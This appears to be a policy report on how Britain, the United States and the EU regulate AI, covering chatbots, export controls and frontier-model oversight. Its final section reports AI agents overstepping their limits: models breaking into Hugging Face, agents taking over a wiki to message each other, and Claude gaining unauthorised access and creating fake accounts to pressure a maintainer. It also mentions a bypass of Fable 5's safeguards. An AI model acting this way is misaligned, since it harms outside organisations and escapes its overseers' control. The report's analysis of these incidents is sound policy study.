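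### The 2023 plan

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out this approach in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government chose to rely on existing regulators rather than create a new one for AI, and gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions and get redress. A central function inside government would monitor risks across the economy, look for gaps and help regulators act consistently.

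Ministers gave the principles no legal force, but expected to add a duty for regulators to take them into account. According to JD Supra's *The UK's New AI Proposals*, the government would publish a roadmap within six months, agree within a year which organisations would help deliver the first central functions, and have a first version of the central function running after that.

| Part of the plan | Position in late 2026 |
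|---|---|
| Five principles | In use as guidance |
| Existing regulators apply them | Yes, each under its own laws |
| Legal duty to take the principles into account | Not introduced |
| Central function to monitor risks and find gaps | Started, but no single body coordinates AI regulation |
| Help for companies that deal with several regulators | A joint advice service and an online library |

The central function is the most important shortfall, because it was the only part of the plan designed to look for harms between sectors. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that many regulators tackle some AI harms but nobody coordinates them, which leaves some people without redress. The principles still lack a legal basis. In June, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to give them one, according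 to the debate record on Parallel Parliament (2026).

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government had not introduced such a law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). That month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). On 7 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law because it could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*.

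### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain's closest thing to a coordinator is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Its four members are the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and Ofcom. The FCA describes it as a voluntary forum. It began in July 2020, and the FCA moved from observer to full member in April 2021.

The forum mostly produces research and advice. Staff from the four regulators do joint horizon scanning, studying how a new technology will affect all of their fields. The workplan for 2026/27 (DRCF, 2026) adds research into which AI risks consumers will accept, a review of the measures regulators have for managing those risks, and a "Research Lab" to align the members' research programmes. In July 2026 the forum also published lessons from its members' use of generative AI, according to SCL's *DRCF shares insights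 about innovating with generative AI* (2026).

The DRCF's most practical project has been the AI and Digital Hub. A company whose product raised questions for at least two member regulators could ask them together and get one informal answer. The forum also published case studies for others to learn from. The DRCF's *News & Events* page records a grant of £800,000 in September 2025 for an online library of digital regulation. That is a modest sum for work across four regulators, and the forum relies heavily on its members' staff.

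These services help companies that want to comply with the law. They do much less for the applicant in Leeds, because the forum does not investigate anyone and cannot order a member to open a case. If two members disagree about who should act, they have to settle it themselves. Even Ireland's AI office is better placed to notice a neglected harm, because it receives copies of serious incident reports.

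Ofcom's director for online safety technology, Andrew Breeze, seemed to accept that no body currently coordinates the regulators. He told a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in February 2026 that if there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise.

### Regulators outside the forum

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Most of them are therefore outside the forum. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees AI in medical devices, the Health and Safety Executive covers AI that could injure workers, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) covers discrimination. The EHRC has worked with the forum on fairness in AI, but Breeze called this a one-off project.

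Regulators outside the forum can also have much less money. Ofcom told the committee that it employed about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was considered the minimum for its legal duties, and it has taken on more work since. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said this amounted to a cut of 35% over ten years. She said that a lack of capacity was a bigger problem in tackling biased AI than a lack of powers. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

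This capacity gap affects the EHRC, the body best suited to the Leeds applicant's complaint. Stephenson described a case in which facial recognition software failed to recognise an Uber Eats driver, who then could not log on to work. He could not have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. The EHRC's frozen budget limits how many such cases it can support.

### Where the gaps are

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, mapped the coverage of the 2023 plan soon after the government published it. The institute found that recruitment and employment had no comprehensive oversight, even within sectors that had a regulator. An uneven network of bodies oversaw AI in schools and policing. Often nobody directly regulated central government work such as administering benefits or detecting tax fraud.

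Stephenson gave an example of that last kind, in which the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, tried to identify people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the person had not left permanently. Some had returned over the land border from Ireland, so the travel data did not show them coming back. The ICO and the EHRC have powers over parts of such a system, but neither supervises the benefits system the way a medical regulator supervises hospital devices.

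Regulators' own AI strategies are a poor way to discover gaps like this. The government asked leading regulators to publish them in 2024, and some have continued to do so. Global Relay's *UK information watchdog publishes details of 2026/27 AI workplan* describes the ICO's latest plans to clarify standards and give people more control over their data. Each strategy covers only what one regulator will do within its own remit, so thirteen good strategies could still leave out the same harm.

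Finance has experienced regulators with wide powers, but in January 2026 a committee of MPs accused them of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the Treasury Committee urged the FCA and the Bank of England to test how firms would cope with a market shock triggered by automated systems. It also wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee.

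The committee also criticised the authorities for not using new powers over the AI and cloud companies that banks depend on, as The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* reports. The Treasury decides which suppliers the powers cover, and the financial regulators can recommend candidates. By January, a year after the scheme began, the Treasury had not designated any. This looks like a waiting gap, because each side could wait for the other to act first. Firms also told the MPs that unclear rules had a "chilling effect" on their use of advanced AI.

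Some gaps are deliberate. Breeze told the human rights committee that he knew of no British organisation that regulates misinformation that is legal but harmful to adults. Parliament had decided to leave such misinformation out of the Online Safety Act, so a coordinator that found this gap could only report that it was deliberate.

### How chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act

The gap for chatbots seems accidental. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 to deal with three kinds of service: platforms where users share content, search engines and pornography sites. Chatbots do not clearly belong to any of these, so whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on its features.

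| What the chatbot does | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Lets users share its output with other users | Yes, as a platform |
| Searches the live internet | Yes, as a search service |
| Makes pornographic images | Yes, but mainly with a duty to keep children out |
| Answers one person privately, without searching | Generally no |

The last row includes many companion chatbots, which may talk with a lonely teenager for hours. If one encouraged the teenager to self-harm, Ofcom could not apply the illegal-content duties that social networks have.

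Ofcom first explained how the Act applied to generative AI in an open letter in November 2024. But in April 2025, Andy Burrows, who runs the suicide prevention charity the Molly Rose Foundation, complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the duties on illegal content (The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*). Members of the House of Lords then raised the problem while debating a crime bill. Viscount Colville said that Baroness Kidron had spotted an issue that he had missed and that he feared the regulator might have missed too (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

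Ofcom published a fuller explanation, *AI chatbots and online regulation*, on 18 December 2025, days before the abuse of Grok began. On 3 February 2026, it said it was not investigating xAI over the standalone service, although it was still demanding answers from the company about the risks. Ofcom could act only on harms that the Act covered, and any new powers were up to the government and Parliament.

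Ofcom was probably right that it lacked the power, at least over private chatbots that do not search, because the government accepted this and asked Parliament to change the law. This was therefore probably not a case of an agency "under-reaching", as Gersen says agencies sometimes do. In February Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that he would close the loophole (City AM's *Starmer closes chatbot loophole in Online Safety Act*).

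Parliament has not yet closed this gap. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister amend the Online Safety Act through regulations, without a further act of Parliament. The minister may extend the duties on illegal content to AI services, including foreign ones with links to Britain, and let Ofcom fine those services and demand information from them. The section itself puts no duty on chatbots. Section 249 requires the government only to report to Parliament on its progress by 31 December 2026, unless it presents draft regulations before then.

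The government's consultation on how to use the power opened on 8 December and will close on 26 January 2027. The regulations are due later in 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Ofcom could then fine a chatbot's provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

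The first regulations will therefore come more than two years after Ofcom's open letter. The power lets a minister amend "any provision" of the Act for these purposes, which is meant to make the next change faster but gives Parliament less control over the details. But it is limited to illegal content and the use of AI for certain crimes, so it would not cover a chatbot that gives bad but legal advice.

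### The AI Security Institute

Frontier models raise a different problem, because a regulator may need to examine them before anyone has put them to a particular use. Britain created the AI Safety Institute for this in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its more than one hundred technical experts test models before and after release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

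The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill. If it finds a serious danger, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot stop the release. According to Computer Weekly, MPs on the Commons science committee were concerned in 2024 by reports that some developers had not given the institute the early access they had promised.

*Guardrails for growth*, a Commons report published in November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that the institute "is not a regulator". It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reports and of any power to demand access to models or halt their deployment. The committee adds that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

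When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*). That answer is reasonable for the CV-screening tool, but it does not work for an unreleased model, which is not yet used in any regulator's sector.

The government has since moved some way towards compulsory rules. In October 2026 it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Reynolds's objection to an AI law could apply to this clause too, since a company that dislikes compulsory tests could keep its newest model out of Britain.

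His worry has some basis, since the leading developers are mostly American and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. But OpenAI still offers ChatGPT in the EU, where the Commission has been able to enforce duties on the company's models since August. The threat of withdrawal also weakens the case for relying on goodwill, because a company that would leave to avoid a law could just as easily stop cooperating with a voluntary institute.

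### Expertise without an owner

The British model's defenders say that sector regulators understand their fields and can adapt general laws to new technology. The ICO's work supports this. Data protection law applies wherever a company processes personal data, so the ICO could investigate xAI over Grok when Ofcom could not. A 2025 law also lets the ICO require a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. Stephenson considers healthcare well regulated, and a new AI agency would struggle to match the existing healthcare regulators' knowledge of medicine.

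But the regulators can adapt only as far as their laws allow, and nobody is responsible for finding out what those laws don't cover. A charity and a few peers pressed the government about the problem with chatbots, but ministers acted only after a scandal. At the February hearing, the committee's chair asked whether any harms fell outside all three regulators' remits. Breeze said nothing immediately sprang to mind, then mentioned chatbots and image generators as "edge cases". A central function that did what the white paper promised might have asked Parliament for the missing power in 2024.

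A general AI law would not necessarily have prevented the gap. The EU had one and still needed a new ban, which took effect about eleven months after the Grok scandal. British ministers will take more than a year to write their regulations, though these could cover a wider range of illegal content. Even a dedicated AI regulator would have needed a legal power over private chatbots to act.

The case for the British approach is weakest for frontier models. Sector regulators have little experience testing them, and the government's experts work at an institute that cannot require a developer to do anything.

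## The United States: federal agencies, states and export controls

Like Britain, the United States has no general AI law. Federal agencies apply statutes that Congress passed for other purposes, and the states pass their own laws and bring their own lawsuits. Neither the agencies nor the states had clear power to stop the release of a frontier model. When the federal government wanted two frontier models withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls.

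### Older statutes and new technology

| Federal agency | What its laws cover | Example involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years (2023) |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Discrimination at work | Won $365,000 from a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants (2023) |
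| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Loans and other consumer finance | Told lenders to give specific reasons when an algorithm refuses credit (2022) |
| Food and Drug Administration | Medicines and medical devices | Had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by mid-2025 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Vehicle defects | Pressed Tesla to recall about two million cars over its Autopilot system (2023) |

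The FTC has the widest reach because the law it enforces applies to most industries. If a vendor advertises its CV-screening tool as free of bias without testing it, the FTC can treat the claim as deception without having to show that any applicant suffered discrimination. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering consumers' money.

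The Food and Drug Administration is the only agency in the table that routinely checks products before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the road safety agency looks for defects once they are on sale. Tesla made its 2023 repair through a software update, but the cars had already been on the road for years.

### What the agencies have withdrawn since 2023

In April 2023, the FTC, the EEOC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division issued a joint statement on bias in automated systems. They said existing laws applied to AI as they did to any other practice, and promised to enforce them. The statement created no new duties, so its value depended on whether the agencies kept that promise.

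The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pulled back on AI enforcement in 2025. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January. In April, President Donald Trump told agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. The EEOC then set out to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, saying the order unduly burdened innovation.

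Suppose an applicant in Chicago believes the CV-screening tool marked her down for a career break. That is a disparate-impact claim, because more women than men take such breaks. She can still sue, since Congress has not repealed the law behind her claim. But the EEOC is unlikely to investigate for her, and she would need to find a lawyer and pay for the technical evidence. More staff would not make the EEOC act, because the government has chosen not to use the agency's legal power to do so.

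Private lawsuits can still change the law. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software, sued Workday itself for discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim.

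### The states as a second layer

The applicant in Chicago can also turn to state law. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and she can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights. State law still protects her after the federal agency has withdrawn, which is the kind of insurance Landau had in mind. An applicant in a state without such a law has less protection.

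State attorneys general also enforce general consumer protection laws, as Oregon and Virginia are doing over the Grok images. Three states have written laws specifically for frontier models. Two of these, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
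|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could uncover problems that a developer missed or left out of its reports, while the other two states rely much more on what developers tell them.

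The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to be covered, whereas the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their turnover. The California and New York laws also mainly require disclosure, and neither sets up a process for blocking a dangerous release.

### Attempts to override state laws

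The federal government has tried to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed other departments to look for ways to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" rules.

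An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress has not passed such an act, but the industry is still pressing for one. In October 2026, Politico published a bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was not precise enough.

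Until Congress acts, a developer has to plan for three sets of state rules. This adds modest costs for companies with revenues above $500 million, and the three laws overlap a good deal. The argument for a national law is stronger if the law sets its own standard than if it only removes the states' rules.

### Character.AI: lawsuits, inquiries and a bankruptcy

Character.AI let people, many of them teenagers, talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google, its business partner, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said he had become deeply attached to one of the chatbots. Other families also sued. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no court decided whether the companies were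 legally responsible.

Public authorities moved more slowly. Texas opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. The FTC was using its power to study an industry, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. By the time Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the company had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The families' lawsuits and the publicity around them probably did more to cause that change than any regulator did.

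Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its assets included its users' conversations, which can be extremely private. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of these conversations, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

The attorneys general could not forbid the sale. That decision is up to the bankruptcy court, whose usual task is to recover as much money as possible for creditors. American bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would break a company's own privacy policy, and the court can hear from an independent privacy ombudsman before it decides. But this protection depends heavily on what the company promised its users.

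In early December, a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. That exception is valuable, but the new owner will still receive adults' chats.

### The June order on frontier models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The government responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose some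 of those partners together.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order's definition does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wanted the test to include those dangers and to consider models that companies keep for internal use.

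The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead work on the framework and consult the White House and the Commerce Department, among others. The Treasury alone leads a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* questions that choice, because most of the government's cyber expertise is in departments that the Treasury only has to consult. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget. The report also warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to join.

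The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not have created one anyway without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and the courts would probably stop any attempt quickly.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market without a licensing law.

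| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce restricts both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
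| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the restrictions |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |

Export controls let Commerce require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing the technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company by confidential letter, without consulting the public. It has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the letter to Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

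The letter barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

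The government could reply that a foreign company can collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train its own model, which Anthropic itself has complained about. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. That argument could justify restricting those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to claim that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

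### Fast action, few reasons and an uncertain appeal

The main advantage of export controls was speed. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and disabled the models within hours. The EU's AI Office can take four months just to answer a national authority's request to open a case. That difference would matter a great deal if a model really were helping people to attack hospitals or power grids.

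Export controls restrict who receives a technology, but the government's complaint was about faulty safeguards. An American criminal could exploit a weakness in Fable 5 as easily as a foreign criminal could, yet the letter did not restrict Americans. It affected them only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. The restrictions also stopped companies from using the models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

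The government gave few reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details of the security concern. The two sides later gave very different accounts, though both began with a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

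David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full cyber abilities.

Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had found several software flaws and written code to exploit one of them. Anthropic said every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. It said the Commerce Department's AI testers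 considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and officials had an interest in defending their decision. A published finding would have let outsiders judge between them. It would also have helped the government answer the suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

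Congress has exempted Commerce's work under the export control law from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies, so a court may be unable to make the government explain itself. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), 22 states and the District of Columbia tried to stop the government from moving the files for 3D-printed guns to a different export regime. The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the exemption when it ordered the dismissal of their case. One of the three judges dissented, objecting that the new regime would escape appropriate oversight.

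Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the June letter, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped the case after Commerce lifted the restrictions, according to Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. As a result, no judge has decided whether remote access is an export, and Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

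### A licensing system in practice?

On 26 June, OpenAI said it was initially giving GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government cleared the model for broad release around 8 July. By early August, officials had finished the voluntary framework, but they did not publish it.

In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner notes that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

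Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the Trump administration, and made the argument at greater length in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The article accepts that another president might also have acted against Mythos. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, had reached much the same view as Conner.

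The label fits the effect on developers, because few will ignore a request from a government that has just switched off a competitor's product. But an ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a way to apply, and usually a right to be given reasons and to appeal. Developers here bear the burden of a licence without those protections. The public doesn't get the full benefit of a licence either, because a company could decline to take part, and the government would then have to decide whether to risk another export letter.

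The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September to obtain the framework and its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the cyber tests would help developers train their models to pass them and might help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simpler threshold, so developers at least know whether the government might review their model.

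### Bills before Congress

*War on the Rocks*, a national security publication, distinguishes two needs that were conflated in June. A government needs a credible body to evaluate models and the legal power to act on its findings. Britain has such a body but lacks the legal power. In June, the United States had testers in the Commerce Department, but its power to act came from an export law, and nothing required Commerce to base its decision on the testers' findings.

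Several bills would address some of these gaps. The remote access bill would settle whether using a model from abroad can be an export, but it would not set a standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require security tests and independent audits of frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders of serious incidents. The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act address government powers over the most capable models.

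Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a single federal AI body in September 2026. It could combine work that the June order divides among the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and the White House. To replace the export letter, it would also need its own power to restrict a model quickly, with published reasons and a way to challenge the restriction in court. It would help the applicant in Chicago much less, because her complaint is about discrimination at work and she would still depend on the EEOC, her state and the courts.

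## Frontier models: which regulator could act on the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that the model with the "broadest confirmed role" was a research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. Most of the powers described so far concern products that somebody sells or uses. It is less clear who can act when the danger comes from a model that isn't for sale.

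### The incidents of 2026

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, also reached outside systems in at least five other cases.

| Incident | When | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages | Spring | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| OpenAI agents used RubyGems, an online software registry | May | Outside researchers described it on 11 September |
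| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in mid-July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests | Summer | Anthropic disclosed it in late July |
| Claude submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute | July | The institute published an account in October |
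| Google's Gemini accessed three companies' systems during a test | Not stated | Google disclosed it on 18 September |

The known consequences vary a lot. The agents on the German wiki wrote about 18,000 posts in two months, but nobody has shown that they stole or damaged anything, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Researchers say the agents in the RubyGems case tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says it could not confirm this and that the agents did harmless tasks and fetched public information. In the British test, Claude also created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute reported no harm in its own account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

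Outsiders detected three of the six incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the Hugging Face investigation said OpenAI noticed what its models were doing only after someone had notified the FBI. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, which weakens every law that relies on their reports.

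### Who could act on the Hugging Face breach

The table shows what was publicly known by early December.

| Authority | What it has power over | Who told it, and when | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's AI Office | Developers' duties for general-purpose models | OpenAI, by late August | Asked OpenAI for information |
| National AI authorities | Most AI systems that other companies build on a model | No report known | No action known |
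| Data protection authorities | Any personal data the breach exposed | No report known | No action known |
| European cybersecurity authorities | How organisations in certain sectors protect themselves and report attacks | No report known | No action known |
| FBI and other police forces | Computer crime | Hugging Face told law enforcement by mid-July | The FBI declined to comment |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Not known | Demanded documents in October |
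| Alabama's attorney general | State law | Not known | Sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents | No report known | No action known |

At least three authorities have used their powers in response to the breach, but most of the authorities in the table can examine only one aspect of it. The central question is how OpenAI contains models that can break into other companies, and in Europe only the AI Office has a law written to address that.

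The FTC is looking for violations of consumer protection law. Its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic run to more than 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Hugging Face is a business, so the strongest consumer case might be that the developers misled their own customers about their safeguards. Such a case could lead developers to make better promises without settling how they should run a dangerous test.

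Prosecutors have a different problem, because the main computer crime laws in the EU and the United States generally require someone to have broken into a system intentionally. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face, and a model cannot be a defendant. A legal non-profit has instead sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit.

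Data protection and cybersecurity laws apply first to the organization that was attacked. Hugging Face had to protect its own systems, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If the intruders copied personal data, a data protection authority could also ask OpenAI what happened to that data.

It is unclear how much the American government knew. The National (2026) asked the FBI whether OpenAI had told the federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. The White House's cyber office had not replied by publication. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* suggests that Congress ask when OpenAI noticed the breach, when it told Hugging Face, and whether it had a procedure for alerting the government. It notes that policymakers for now depend on what the companies choose to disclose.

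### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Office's power over OpenAI in this case depends on three provisions.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. A model that accidentally leaves a closed test and reaches a real company does not fit this definition well.

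Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model mainly by its abilities but excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A model can therefore first meet the definition on its release date without becoming any more capable.

It is unclear how the word "before" applies to a model that the company never plans to release. The exclusion could last for as long as the model stays unreleased, or it may have been meant only for models intended for release, in which case it would not protect a permanently internal one.

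Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The risks they must assess include those from developing the model. The Commission says these duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

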